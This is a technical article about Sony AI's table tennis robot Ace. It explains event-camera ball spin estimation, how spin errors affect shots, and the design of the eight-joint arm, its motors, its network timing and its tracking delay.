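The accurate method uses contrast maximisation, which Nakabayashi, Higa and colleagues were the first to apply to ball spin, in *Event-based Ball Spin Estimation in Sports*. Suppose a ball is spinning at 500 rad/s, and the same corner of a letter in its logo causes two events 2 ms apart. The ball turns by 1 rad between them, so the events are far apart in the picture. If a program guesses 500 rad/s and turns each event back by the corresponding angle, both end up in the same place. A guess of 450 rad/s leaves them 0.1 rad apart, or 2 mm on the ball's surface, and for events 10 ms apart the gap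 is 1 cm. The right guess therefore lines up the events into a sharp image of the logo, while any wrong guess blurs it.

Hu and colleagues carry this out in the following steps:

1. The ball detector finds the centre $(c_x, c_y)$ and radius $r$ of the ball in the picture, and the program discards all events outside that circle.
2. The program places each event, at pixel $(u, v)$, on a sphere of radius 1:

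$$x = \frac{u-c_x}{r}, \qquad y = \frac{v-c_y}{r}, \qquad z = -\sqrt{1-x^2-y^2}.$$

3. It makes a first estimate from optical flow. A point $\mathbf{x}$ on the sphere moves with velocity $\boldsymbol{\omega}\times\mathbf{x}$, so many measured velocities together determine $\boldsymbol{\omega}$. Each one helps only in part, because sliding an edge along its own length changes nothing in the picture.
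4. It takes a candidate spin, turns every event back to a common reference time, and counts how many land in each cell of a grid of latitude and longitude. The result is an image $I(\boldsymbol{\omega})$.
5. It searches for the spin that gives the image the most contrast, measured by the variance of the counts:

$$\boldsymbol{\omega}^* = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\omega}}\ \mathrm{Var}\big(I(\boldsymbol{\omega})\big).$$

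The search tries many amounts of spin first and then adjusts the amount and the axis together.

The spherical grid avoids a problem with the flat image that Nakabayashi and colleagues had used. Near the ball's outline, a flat image squeezes a large area of the ball's surface into a few pixels, so a wrong spin estimate that pushes events towards the outline can also produce high contrast.

To measure the accuracy, Hu and colleagues put balls on motorised spinners, where the motor supplies the true rate and a printed marker the true axis. The 108 table tennis recordings covered topspin, sidespin and corkspin, with the logo in four orientations, at 105 to 942 rad/s. Golf balls, tennis balls and baseballs provided another ten. The results on the spinners were:

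| Method | Error in amount | Error in axis | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow, Gossard and colleagues | 35.2% | 37.1° | 7.7 ms |
| Optical flow, Hu and colleagues | 17.3% | 9.0° | 7.3 ms |
| Flat contrast maximisation, Nakabayashi and colleagues | 8.2% | 5.0° | 317 ms |
| Spherical contrast maximisation, Hu and colleagues | 1.2% | 1.5° | 37 ms |

These conditions were favourable, since the balls stayed in one place and the researchers left out moments when the logo was out of sight. For a harder test, they put a gaze control system beside a fixed event camera with a wide-angle lens, both 2 m from a ball machine, and recorded the same 30 shots with each. The spherical method was off by 2.1% and 5.4° with the gaze control system, but it could not produce a result from the fixed camera because there were too few events on the ball. The optical flow method of Gossard and colleagues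 did run on the fixed camera's data, but it measured the ball's flight instead of its spin, so its axis was off by 89° on average, no better than random guessing.

Both cameras in that comparison were event cameras, so the difference came from the lens and the mirrors. But the balls had dots all over, so the comparison didn't test the system's main difficulty in a match, which is that the ball's logo can turn out of sight.

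### Getting an answer during a rally

At 37 ms per estimate, the accurate method is too slow for a rally, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it. They recorded 3,969 shots from matches and a ball machine, about four hours of data, and ran the accurate method on them. Its estimates served as the labels for training and testing, so no one had to label the data by hand. The network's input is an image of the last 15 ms of events, in which each pixel's value depends on how recently it fired. Events from pixels getting brighter and pixels getting darker go into separate layers.

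The network gives three components of spin and, for each, a measure of its own uncertainty. During training, it adjusts its weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=x,y,z}\left(e^{-s_i}\,(\omega_i-\hat{\omega}_i)^2 + s_i\right)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the answer from the accurate method, $\hat\omega_i$ is the network's estimate, and $s_i$ is the logarithm of the network's predicted variance. A large $s_i$ reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate but adds a penalty of its own. The sum is smallest when the predicted variance matches the actual squared error, so the network learns to report high uncertainty when, for example, the logo is hidden.

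The network finds the axis well but tends to underestimate very high spin, probably because the training data contain few such shots. A graphics processor therefore keeps the network's axis and tries all plausible amounts of spin around it at once, using the contrast test described above. If one of these amounts gives a sharper image than the network's estimate of the amount, it replaces that estimate.

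Finally, a filter averages up to 45 recent estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones and rejecting outliers. The filter assumes that spin stays constant in flight, and it resets after each hit or bounce. All three gaze control systems estimate spin, and Ace uses the estimate with the lowest uncertainty. In April 2026, Sony AI gave the output rate as up to 700 estimates a second, a little below Hu and colleagues' 750.

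The system is less immediate than these rates and the 3 ms latency suggest, because each estimate uses 15 ms of events. At 750 estimates a second, successive estimates share more than 90% of their data. A full set of 45 estimates spans about 75 ms and contains only about five separate 15 ms stretches. If errors in separate stretches are independent, averaging the whole set cuts the random error roughly in half, whereas averaging 45 independent measurements would cut it to about a seventh.

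For the first 15 ms after a hit, the network has to work with either a shorter stretch of events or a mixture from before and after the hit. At 1,000 rad/s, the ball turns more than twice in 15 ms, so the logo is almost certain to come into view. At 100 rad/s, it makes only about a quarter of a turn, and the logo may stay hidden. Slow spin can therefore take longer to measure than fast spin, although it also affects the ball less.

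### How accurate Ace's measurements are

Torrente and colleagues say that Ace measures the amount of spin with a 9% error. This is presumably Hu and colleagues' 8.8% mismatch with the accurate method. That method had its own errors in flight, 2.1% for the amount of spin and 5.4° for the axis. If the two methods' errors are independent, the total error in the amount is still about 9%, but the axis error rises from 6.4° to more than 8°.

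The 8.8% and 6.4° figures also cover only the half of the test estimates with the lowest predicted uncertainty. This selection is partly justified because in a match Ace takes the most certain of three views and then averages. The standard deviation around the 8.8% is 12.4 percentage points, so many errors must be well below 9% and some far above it. Errors also grow with spin, so the system is least accurate on some of the hardest shots.

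Most of the system's failures happen because the logo is out of sight. Hu and colleagues examined 2,642 flights from seven elite matches and found that the logo was hidden for more than half the flight in 2.2% of them, or about eight flights per match. The worst case is a logo at one end of the spin axis, where it either turns on the spot or never comes into view. Placing cameras on different sides of the court helps because one may see the logo when another can't.

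A consistent error in the spin measurements would do less harm than a random one, because Conti and colleagues fitted their Magnus coefficients to spins measured by the same gaze control systems, after removing flights with uncertain estimates. If these systems always measured spin 5% too low, the fitted coefficients would be correspondingly too high, and the predicted flight would still be about right. The fit cannot compensate for errors that change from one shot to the next.

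### What a 9% error does to a shot

Suppose an opponent hits a heavy topspin ball from above the far end of the table. The ball leaves the racket with its underside 0.2 m above the table surface, travelling at 10.5 m/s, 10° upwards, with 600 rad/s of spin. Solving the flight equation in small time steps, with Conti and colleagues' Magnus coefficients and a fixed drag coefficient of 0.48, gives a landing point 2.45 m down the table after 0.28 s, which is 29 cm inside the end line.

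If a spin of 600 rad/s is measured 9% too high, at 654 rad/s, the predicted landing point is 6 cm too short, and if it is measured 9% too low, at 546 rad/s, the point is 8 cm too long. An axis error of 6.4° matters about as much, because it adds a false component of 600 × sin 6.4°, or 67 rad/s, in another direction. If that component is sidespin, the predicted landing point moves 3 to 4 cm sideways. If it is corkspin, the predicted flight hardly changes, but the predicted bounce gains about 0.4 m/s of sideways speed, which puts the predicted position off by about 4 cm a tenth of a second later.

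The 9% spin error is less serious for positioning the racket than it seems from the 6 to 8 cm figure. Topspin mostly pushes the ball down, so an error in its value changes when the ball lands much more than how far along the table it is at a given moment. The bounce adds little to the error. The underside of this ball slips backwards over the table at almost 5 m/s, too fast for friction to stop the slipping during the contact, so friction adds about 1.35 m/s of forward speed for all three spin values. A tenth of a second after the bounce, the three predicted positions differ by only a few centimetres, which the racket is wide enough to cover.

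The angle of the racket is a bigger problem. A spin error of 54 rad/s puts the estimated speed of the ball's surface off by 1.1 m/s, and in Conti and colleagues' racket model, the rubber converts about 70% of this into motion of the ball along the racket's face. With a nearly upright racket, the return's vertical speed is therefore off by about 0.7 m/s. If the ball travels at 10 m/s from half a metre behind the table, it reaches the net about 0.2 s later, roughly 15 cm too high or too low, which is about the height of the net. Ace gets new spin measurements after the bounce, but it has little time to collect them because, according to Sony AI, it tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than human players do.

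## The eight-joint arm: targets, geometry, weight and motors

Sony AI could not buy an arm fast enough to get the racket to the ball in time. The team first tried a commercial six-axis robot and belt-driven slides, according to *AI Wins Against Professional Table Tennis Player!* (2026) by THK, the Japanese company that made Ace's sliding base. These machines accelerated too slowly, could not carry enough and lagged too far behind their commands. Mukai and colleagues found that air resistance on the racket during fast swings could overload an industrial arm's motors, and the arm stopped with an alarm. The team therefore designed its own arm, and began by measuring how good players move.

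### From players' strokes to targets

Two advanced players with university league experience demonstrated serves and rally strokes, forehand and backhand, while a motion capture system recorded the centres of their rackets. Mukai and colleagues used these paths to choose the space that Ace's racket has to reach, which is 3.6 m long and 3.6 m wide and extends from 0.3 m below the tabletop to 0.9 m above it. The robot's half of the table takes up 1.37 m of the length and 1.525 m of the width, which leaves about 2.2 m behind the table and 1 m on either side. Since the tabletop is 0.76 m high, the racket works between 0.46 m and 1.66 m above the floor.

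The human opponent has 7 m by 7 m, according to THK, which is almost four times Ace's floor area. Ace can manage with less room because it tends to hit the ball soon after the bounce, but it could not play a long defensive rally from 4 m back even if its policy learned to. Two players and a set of demonstration strokes are little data on which to base a robot meant to beat professionals, and the recordings probably missed the lobs and wide retrievals that take players far from the table.

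The targets were a racket speed of 20 m/s, about what elite players reach in a smash, and a time of 0.8 s for a full stroke, from one hit to the next. Mukai and colleagues timed two professional-league players, who took 0.79 s when they exchanged moderate forehand drives near the table. Their match rallies were slower on average, so 0.8 s is fast enough for most shots. It is too slow for their quickest interval, 0.67 s, but a player under that much pressure would probably block or play a short stroke instead of a full swing.

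Together, these two targets require high acceleration. A full cycle contains a swing and a return, and the racket has to speed up and slow down in each. If it has a quarter of the cycle, 0.2 s, to get from rest to 20 m/s, its average acceleration is 100 m/s², about ten times that of gravity. Accelerating a racket of about 180 g at that rate takes 18 N, the weight of almost 2 kg.

Air resistance adds to this. The drag term from the ball's flight equation, $\tfrac{1}{2}C_D\,\rho A v^2$, also applies to the racket. For a flat plate moving face-on, $C_D$ is about 1.2, and a typical racket blade has an area of about 185 cm², which gives 5.3 N at 20 m/s. Mukai and colleagues simulated the airflow around a racket and got 5.8 N, more than three times the racket's weight. They therefore required the arm to withstand at least 6 N at the racket during fast movement, which leaves little margin. Ace has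 since reached 22 m/s in a swing test. At that speed, the same racket would meet 7 N of drag if it moved face-on, but in most fast strokes it is tilted and meets less.

### Why eight joints

Mukai and colleagues call eight degrees of freedom the minimum for competitive shots. They count three for the racket's position, two for its orientation, and three for the speed and direction of its movement. Orientation needs only two because turning the racket about the line perpendicular to its face changes only where the handle points, not where the ball goes.

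This count is a rule of thumb rather than a proof. The velocity $\mathbf{v}$ of the racket depends on the joints through

$$\mathbf{v} = J(\mathbf{q})\,\dot{\mathbf{q}},$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ lists the joint positions, $\dot{\mathbf{q}}$ lists the joint speeds, and the matrix $J$ converts one kind of speed into the other. Five joints are enough to put the racket in a chosen place at a chosen angle. In most postures, the speeds of those same five joints can also give it any velocity. Torrente and colleagues mention an earlier table tennis robot with a five-joint arm, which hit balls along a fixed plane.

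A five-joint arm can hold the racket at a given position and angle in only a few postures, and $J$ differs from one posture to the next. In some postures, a joint would have to turn impossibly fast to move the racket at 20 m/s in the required direction. An eight-joint arm can hold the racket at the same position and angle in a continuous range of postures, so the control policy can use one that lets the racket move quickly in that direction.

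### What each joint does

Ace has two sliding joints, X and Y, at the bottom and six rotating joints, J1 to J6, in the arm above them. The gear ratio in the table is how many times the motor turns for each turn of the joint.

| Joint | Main job | Gear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| X slide | Moves the arm towards or away from the net | none |
| Y slide | Moves the arm from side to side | none |
| J1 | Turns the swing plane left or right | 80:1 |
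| J2 | Tilts the swing plane | 80:1 |
| J3 | Adds speed within the swing plane | 50:1 |
| J4 | Adds speed within the swing plane | 57.5:1 |
| J5 | Adds speed within the swing plane | 80:1 |
| J6 | Tilts the racket | 20:1 |

The slides do part of what a player's legs do. According to THK's specifications (2026), they can travel 925 mm and 750 mm and accelerate at 2 G (twice gravity), and the unit has a mass of 900 kg. Linear motors drive the slides directly, without belts or gears.

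If a slide speeds up for half the distance $d$ and brakes for the other half, both at acceleration $a$, the move takes

$$T = 2\sqrt{d/a}.$$

Travelling the full 750 mm at 2 G takes 0.39 s. A round trip therefore takes about 0.8 s, which matches both THK's figure for a back-and-forth stroke and the target for a full swing.

The first version of the slides was not rigid enough, and its moving platform vibrated at high speed. Sony AI had a third guide rail added. The second version had three times the thrust and 1.5 times the acceleration. If both versions used their full thrust, the moving mass must have roughly doubled, presumably because of the stiffer structure.

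Sony AI later lowered the top speed of the Y slide to raise its acceleration from 2 G to 2.5 G. That makes sense for table tennis, where most sideways moves are short. A 30 cm move takes 0.22 s at 2.5 G and 0.25 s at 2 G, and the slide reaches at most 2.7 m/s during it, so a higher top speed wouldn't shorten the move.

The slides cover only a small part of the 3.6 m workspace, so the arm has to reach roughly 1.3 to 1.4 m from J1 in every horizontal direction to cover the rest. The arm stands on a cantilever, a beam supported at only one end, so that J1 can move out over the table. From there, the racket can reach the net without longer links, which would be heavier and harder to swing.

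J3, J4 and J5 produce most of the racket's speed. Their axes are parallel, so all three swing the racket within one plane. When the arm is straight, their contributions simply add up:

$$v = \omega_3 r_3 + \omega_4 r_4 + \omega_5 r_5.$$

Here $\omega_3$ is the speed at which J3 turns and $r_3$ is the distance from J3 to the centre of the racket, and likewise for J4 and J5. Suppose the three distances are 1.2 m, 0.8 m and 0.4 m, which are round numbers and not Ace's dimensions. The racket reaches 20 m/s if all three joints turn at 8.3 rad/s. If only J3 turned, it would need to turn at 16.7 rad/s, and with its 50:1 gear the motor would spin at about 8,000 turns a minute instead of 4,000.

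A stroke can go in any direction, so the arm must also turn the swing plane. J1 and J2 control the two angles that define the plane's orientation. The racket sweeps around the robot in a flat drive when the plane is nearly level, and can rise steeply behind the ball to brush topspin onto it when the plane is upright. J6 then sets the angle at which the racket face meets the ball. Torrente and colleagues call the three parallel joints the arm's second to fourth, but the rest of their description fits Mukai and colleagues' numbering.

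The design also keeps heavy parts close to the axes they turn around. A part's inertia, its resistance to being turned faster, is its mass times the square of its distance from the axis, so halving a motor's distance cuts its inertia to a quarter. A toothed belt connects the motor to the gear in J1, J4, J5 and J6, so the motor can sit closer to the axis than the gear would otherwise allow. All six rotating joints use Harmonic Drive gears, in which a thin, flexible toothed ring turns inside a rigid one. These gears are light for their gear ratio and have almost no play.

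### An arm without a forehand or backhand

Ace's arm is symmetrical, so a stroke on its left mirrors one on its right. A human player's forehand and backhand are different movements with different reach, and opponents often aim at the body, where the player has to choose between them.

The symmetry also makes training more efficient, because each simulated shot can be mirrored to give the policy a second valid example. If X points along the table, Y across it and Z upwards, mirroring reverses the ball's sideways position and velocity. It also reverses spin about the X and Z axes (corkspin and sidespin) but leaves spin about the Y axis (topspin or backspin) unchanged. The program mirrors the arm's movement in the same way.

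A mirrored stroke hits the ball with the other side of the racket, so the two sides have to behave alike. Table Tennis England's rules require one side to be black and the other a bright colour, but allow the same type of rubber on both. Sony AI also mirrored the serves so that Ace could serve from both the left and the right.

Between shots, Ace's racket points away from the table, whereas a human player waits with the racket in front. Ace's position gives the arm a run-up to either side. To reach speed $v$ from rest over a path of length $s$, the racket needs a constant acceleration of $v^2/2s$. If it starts behind the robot and swings through a quarter-circle with a radius of 1.2 m, the path is 1.9 m long, and reaching 20 m/s takes about 106 m/s². If it started halfway along that path, it would need twice the acceleration or extra time to pull back first.

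### Serving with one hand

Under the laws of table tennis, the server must toss the ball from the open palm of the free hand, without spin, so that it rises at least 16 cm, and strike it as it falls. An umpire may relax these requirements for a player whose physical disability prevents a normal serve. Players who can use only one arm may toss the ball with the racket hand, and Ace, which has no free hand, serves the same way.

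The arm ends in a holder, which takes any standard approved racket, and a small cup for the ball in the handle. Before each serve, the arm goes to a corner of the court, where an automatic feeder places a ball in the cup. The arm then moves to where the toss begins, keeping the racket level so the ball doesn't fall out.

To toss the ball, the arm swings the cup upwards and then slows it down. The ball leaves the cup when the cup starts to slow faster than gravity alone would slow it. To rise 16 cm, the ball must leave at 1.8 m/s or more, and it returns to the same height 0.36 s later. In that time, the racket that threw the ball has to move out from under it, turn and swing at it from another direction. A higher toss leaves more time for a fast swing, but it also gives the ball more time to drift.

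Sony AI's engineers based the toss on recordings of people tossing a ball with one arm, which a program converted into movements of Ace's joints. The arm repeats each toss from the same commands, but small vibrations and air currents still vary the result. Over 15 repeats of one toss, Torrente and colleagues found that the ball was within about 1 cm of its expected position 0.7 s after release. A ball that takes 0.7 s to return to its starting height rises 60 cm. Because the arm does not correct its swing during a serve, a 1 cm error changes where the ball hits the racket, though it is too small to make a 15 cm racket miss.

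The cup's position may cause some of the failed serves. In the test of 100 planned serves, Torrente and colleagues attributed 16 of the 46 failures to unusual tosses, in which the ball left the cup normally but drifted off course in mid-air, although nothing seemed to touch it. They suspect that the racket blade, which is very close to the cup, stirs up the air as it moves away. If so, placing the cup further from the blade might help, but it would add some weight or length at the end of the arm, where both hurt performance most.

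### Taking weight out of the structure

A small saving in weight matters far more near the racket than near the base. Suppose a joint accelerates the arm at 90 rad/s², roughly what the run-up example requires. Removing 0.24 kg at a distance of 0.8 m from the joint reduces the torque (turning force) it needs by

$$0.24 \times 0.8^2 \times 90 \approx 14\ \text{N·m}.$$

At 0.3 m, the same saving is worth only 2 N·m.

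A thinner link is lighter, but it also bends and vibrates more. Mukai and colleagues therefore used topology optimisation, a method in which a program decides where within a given volume a part needs material and where it can be empty. They fixed the surfaces where each part meets its bearings, motors and neighbours, and let the program change everything else. In simplified form, it solved

$$\min_{\Omega}\ m(\Omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\Omega) \ge f_{\min},$$

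where $\Omega$ is the shape of the part, $m$ its mass and $f$ its lowest natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates after a knock. The program describes the surface of the part with a mathematical function and shifts that surface step by step. It removes material that adds much to the weight and little to the stiffness.

The frequency limit prevents the program from making the part too flexible. If we treat a part as a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, its natural frequency is

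$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}},$$

and when the part accelerates at $a$, its own inertia bends it by

$$x = \frac{ma}{k} = \frac{a}{(2\pi f)^2}.$$

At a given acceleration, a part's mass and stiffness affect how far it bends only through its natural frequency. At 100 m/s², a part with a natural frequency of 50 Hz bends by 1 mm, and one with 25 Hz bends by 4 mm.

But a link also has to carry everything beyond it, including the motors and the racket. The frequency limit alone would allow a new design with 29% less mass and 29% less stiffness, because its natural frequency is unchanged, but that design would bend 40% further under the same outside load. Mukai and colleagues therefore checked the stiffness, peak stress and fatigue life of the finished designs separately, using loads from the arm's worst postures at its highest joint speeds and accelerations.

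The engineers' first analysis of the whole robot showed that links 3 and 4, in the outer part of the arm, were the best places to remove weight. Links 1 and 2 were already close to their structural limits, so the engineers left them unchanged and turned to the two large parts of the base, the cantilever and the pedestal.

| Part | Before (kg) | After (kg) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 4 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 29% |
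| Link 3 | 2.27 | 1.70 | 25% |
| Cantilever | 6.16 | 4.30 | 30% |
| Pedestal | 6.23 | 4.00 | 36% |
| Total | 15.50 | 10.60 | 32% |

The optimised shapes look more like bones than machine parts and would be hard to make with conventional cutting tools. The engineers redrew them with walls thick enough to print and extra material on the surfaces that needed precise machining afterwards. They had the links 3D-printed by laser powder bed fusion, in which a laser melts metal powder one thin layer at a time. The metal was Scalmalloy, an aluminium-magnesium alloy with small amounts of scandium and zirconium. After heat treatment, it can withstand stresses of around 470 MPa before it deforms permanently, much more than ordinary aluminium alloys.

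Of the 4.9 kg saved, only the 0.81 kg taken off the two links makes the racket easier to swing. The other 4.09 kg came off the base, which the rotating joints do not move. That reduction helps the slides, which carry the whole robot of about 40 kg. With 4 kg less to push, they can accelerate up to 10% faster with the same thrust, or somewhat less because they also have to move parts of their own.

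Ace already had lighter links in the April 2025 matches. Sony AI reports that it added two optimised base parts after those matches, saving more than 4 kg. These parts must be the cantilever and the pedestal.

### Choosing motors with a torque margin

With lighter links, the motors and gears no longer suited the arm they had to move, so the engineers reconsidered them. They compared designs by torque margin, the share of a motor's or gearbox's available torque that a movement leaves unused:

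$$\text{margin} = \left(1 - \left|\frac{\tau}{\tau_{\max}(\omega)}\right|\right) \times 100\%$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque that the movement requires and $\tau_{\max}(\omega)$ is the most that the motor can produce at speed $\omega$. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so it has less torque available at high speed. A torque that the motor produces easily at rest can therefore be impossible at full speed. A gearbox's torque limit is the same at all speeds.

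If the margin reaches zero, the motor can't deliver the torque the movement needs, and the joint falls behind its command. A policy trained on a simulated arm that always keeps up would hit the ball late or at the wrong angle.

Mukai and colleagues calculated $\tau$ with an inverse dynamics model, which finds the torques needed to produce a given movement, so they didn't have to build every design. The model first calculates the velocity and acceleration of each link, from the base to the racket. It then adds up the forces that each joint has to supply, from the racket back to the base. The engineers included the friction and inertia of the gears, and the results agreed well with the torque they measured from the current in the J2 motor. They ran the model for each design on movements recorded from Ace's arm in several games against elite players, and noted the lowest margin of every motor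 and gearbox.

A bigger motor does not always raise the margin. It is heavier, and every joint between it and the floor has to move that extra weight. Its rotor, the part that spins, is also harder to speed up, and the gear greatly magnifies this effect. Leaving aside gravity and friction, a motor that turns a joint through a gear of ratio $N$ must satisfy

$$N\tau_m = (I_L + N^2 I_r)\,\alpha,$$

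where $\tau_m$ is the motor's torque, $I_L$ the inertia of the arm, $I_r$ the inertia of the rotor and $\alpha$ the acceleration of the joint. With an 80:1 gear, $N^2$ is 6,400. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² then adds 0.32 kg·m² at the joint, as much as a 1 kg weight more than half a metre away. If a larger motor had twice the torque and four times the rotor inertia, a joint with a light load could end up slower than before.

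The engineers compared the original design with a revised one. The revised design had the next larger motors in J1 and J2, and plastic gears instead of steel ones in J6. These are some of the lowest margins that the model predicted:

| Part | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| J2 motor | 5.65% | 53.53% |
| J4 gearbox | 5.88% | 13.48% |
| J3 motor | 6.49% | 11.31% |
| J1 motor | 26.42% | 38.27% |
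| J2 gearbox | 38.45% | 41.44% |
| X slide motor | 48.09% | 47.96% |
| J6 gearbox | 95.43% | 83.23% |

The J2 motor's peak use of its available torque fell from 94.35% in the original design to 46.47% in the revised one. If the required torque stayed about the same, the larger motor must have had roughly twice as much available at the critical moment (94.35/46.47 ≈ 2.03). The original motor could have accelerated the joint only about 6% harder before reaching its limit. With the new motor, the gearbox would reach its limit first, and its 41.44% margin allows about 70% harder acceleration. These figures are predictions, but Mukai and colleagues also measured the J2 motor in matches before and after the upgrade, and its margin clearly increased.

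The rest of the arm gained much less. The lowest margin of any part in the revised design is 11.31%, for the J3 motor, compared with 5.65% for J2 in the original. The torque needed to accelerate the links through the same stroke rises with the square of the speed, so a margin of 11.31% allows every joint to move only about 6% faster.

Even that is probably too optimistic, because the engineers never fitted the plastic gears. The larger motors in J1 and J2 can't have reduced the load on J3 and J4, because they are closer to the base. The higher margins at J3 and J4 must come from the lighter gears near the racket. Without those gears, the margins would presumably have stayed at around 6%, and the same stroke could have been sped up uniformly by only about 3%.

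The plastic gears were strong enough, but durability was a problem. They would have lowered the J6 gearbox's torque margin from 95% to 83%, which would still have been the highest in the arm. However, torque margin measures only how close a part comes to its limit at a given moment, not how quickly gear teeth wear down over thousands of strokes and ball impacts. A worn gear would also make the racket angle less predictable.

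The larger J2 motor was still worthwhile because strokes don't have to load every joint in the same proportion. A retrained policy can use J2 more, and Sony AI reports much higher acceleration at this joint, more aggressive shots and more spin. The retraining also used a larger network and better physics models, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra spin came from the motor. Serves run from a separate plan. Torrente and colleagues found that the motors had torque to spare during serves, so they raised the joint acceleration limits.

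The arm may have changed further since this comparison. THK writes that Sony AI enlarged the motors and gearboxes step by step while keeping the motors from overheating. A motor that can supply a very high torque for a tenth of a second may still get too hot if it does so every 0.8 s for a whole game.

### The rotating base in Zurich

Sony AI's Zurich office has too little room for a regulation court and the full sliding base, so the team there uses a different one with the same arm. It keeps the Y slide but replaces the X slide with a rotating joint, R, whose axis is parallel to that of J1. Suppose R carries J1 at a distance $\ell$ from its own axis. When R turns by an angle $\theta$ from the direction of the net and the slide is at position $s$, J1 is at

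$$x = \ell\cos\theta, \qquad y = s + \ell\sin\theta.$$

The arm moves straight towards the net when R turns and the Y slide cancels the sideways movement. J1 also has to turn back by $\theta$ to keep the arm facing the same way.

The rotating base can make the racket faster. If R turns at 3 rad/s and the racket is 1.8 m from its axis, the base adds 5.4 m/s to the speed the arm produces. When the swing plane is level, the axes of J3, J4 and J5 are also parallel to R, and all five rotations add up.

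The drawback is that the joints also load one another. If R accelerates at 30 rad/s² and J1 at 60 rad/s² in the same direction, the arm beyond J1 accelerates at 90 rad/s². The J1 motor has to supply the torque for the full 90 rad/s², about 50% more than it would need on a non-rotating base. In many strokes, the same applies to J3, J4 and J5. Since the J2 motor upgrade, J3 and J4 have had the least torque to spare, so they might not be able to fully use the extra speed.

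Mukai and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the two bases. They used the sliding base for the matches against professionals because the Tokyo office has enough space for it.

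## How closely the arm follows its commands

A motor with more than enough torque can still put the racket in the wrong place. Mukai and colleagues set limits of 0.4 cm for the error in the racket's position and 0.003 rad (0.17°) for the error in its orientation. These errors are differences between the real arm and the simulated one, so the real racket may lag far behind its command as long as the simulated racket lags by the same amount.

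### What accuracy a shot needs

The engineers chose to allow the racket a position error of 0.4 cm, a tenth of the ball's diameter. A racket 7 cm out of place can still hit the ball, because the largest circle that fits inside the blade has a radius of 7 cm, but the ball would leave at the wrong speed. Ace's racket turns at up to 20 rad/s during a stroke, so a point 7 cm from its centre can move 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 m/s faster or slower than the centre. An error of 0.4 cm limits this difference to 0.08 m/s. The engineers give no calculation to justify choosing a tenth.

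For the rotation target, they worked backwards from the landing point. They assumed that Ace hits the ball 2 m behind the net and 0.3 m above the table, aims at the far end line, 1.37 m beyond the net, and should land the ball within 10 cm of it. If the ball flew in a straight line, landing 10 cm short would take a change in direction of

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{0.3}{2+1.37-0.1} - \arctan\frac{0.3}{2+1.37} \approx 0.0915 - 0.0888 = 0.0027\ \text{rad},$$

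which they round to 0.003.

No legal shot could follow that straight line, because it reaches the net at a height of 12 cm and the net is 15.25 cm high. A real ball flies in an arc and comes down more steeply, so a small error in its initial direction moves the landing point less. Without air resistance, an error of 0.003 rad would move the landing point by about 4 cm for a 10 m/s shot and about 8 cm for a 20 m/s shot, compared with 11 cm for the straight line. The target is therefore stricter than it needs to be to keep the landing error within 10 cm, especially for slower shots.

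The calculation also assumes that tilting the racket by some angle turns the ball's path by the same angle, which is roughly right. In the racket model of Conti and colleagues, a ball without spin that meets the racket head-on changes direction by about 0.8 times the tilt if the ball and racket are both moving at 10 m/s, and by about 1.4 times the tilt if the racket is still. More seriously, Mukai and colleagues set no accuracy target for the racket's velocity, which affects the landing point as directly as its tilt does.

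### From the computer to nine motors

Ace has eight joints but nine motors, because two linear motors drive the X slide together. Every millisecond, the control computer sends a new target position to each motor's amplifier. The amplifier compares the target with the position measured by the motor's encoder and adjusts the current to reduce the difference.

The commands travel over EtherCAT, an industrial network. According to the EtherCAT Technology Group, the computer sends one message through all the devices in turn, and each device reads its part and adds its reply as the message passes through. Only the computer may start a message, which prevents unpredictable delays.

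The message still reaches some amplifiers before others. If each one acted as soon as the message arrived, the joints would move at slightly different times, so every device has its own clock and waits until a set time to act. One device provides the reference time, and the others correct for how long the signal takes to reach them. Ace's clocks agree to within 1 µs, during which a racket at 22 m/s moves 0.02 mm. In the earlier example, where J3 supplied 10 m/s of the racket's speed, a 1 ms delay in J3 alone would put the racket 1 cm off course.

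Regular timing also matters for measuring speed, because a controller typically calculates speed from successive positions. If one reading in a 1 ms cycle comes 10 µs late, the calculated speed is off by 1%.

The same clock produces a 200 Hz pulse, one for every five commands, which synchronises the motors with the nine frame cameras and the three event cameras. Without it, the computer could have accurate positions for the ball and the racket, but from different times. If the ball and the racket each move towards the other at 20 m/s, and one position is 1 ms older than the other, the calculated distance between them is off by 2 cm, five times the position target. The shared pulse also let Hu and colleagues estimate the average time from a camera's exposure to the movement of the mirrors in the gaze control systems.

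### A racket 12.8 cm behind its command

Mukai and colleagues tested the finished arm by having it repeat a full swing every 0.8 s while both slides moved 0.3 m to either side of the middle. The racket reached 22 m/s, 10% above the target speed. At that speed it was 12.8 cm behind its commanded position, almost the width of the blade.

If the racket follows its commanded path exactly but arrives late by a time $\tau$, its distance from the command at speed $v$ is about $v\tau$. The delay is therefore

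$$\tau \approx \frac{0.128\ \text{m}}{22\ \text{m/s}} = 5.8\ \text{ms}.$$

The error rose and fell roughly in proportion to the racket's speed, as it would with a constant delay. If weak motors had caused it, the error would have been largest when the racket was speeding up or braking. Torrente and colleagues put the one-way communication delay at 2 ms, so the amplifiers and motors presumably account for most of the rest of the 5.8 ms. This delay is in addition to the 10.2 ms that Sony AI gives for perception.

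An arm can have a large tracking error even when it follows its path accurately, because it may follow it late. In *ros2_fanuc_interface*, Franceschi, Faroni and colleagues (2025) commanded one joint of an industrial arm, much slower than Ace's, to swing 30° to either side once every four seconds. The joint was on average 7.8° from its commanded position. When they lined up the recordings of the commanded and actual positions by shifting them about 0.31 s, the average difference fell to 0.4°. At twice the frequency, an average difference of 5.2° remained after shifting, because the joint had reached its speed limit and could no longer follow the path.

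A policy can learn to allow for a constant delay of 5.8 ms. But if the delay varied unpredictably by 1 ms either way, a racket moving at top speed could be 2.2 cm ahead of or behind its expected position. At 20 rad/s, its angle would also be off by 0.02 rad, almost seven times the rotation target. To stay within both targets at these speeds, the simulator has to predict the delay to within about 0.15 ms.

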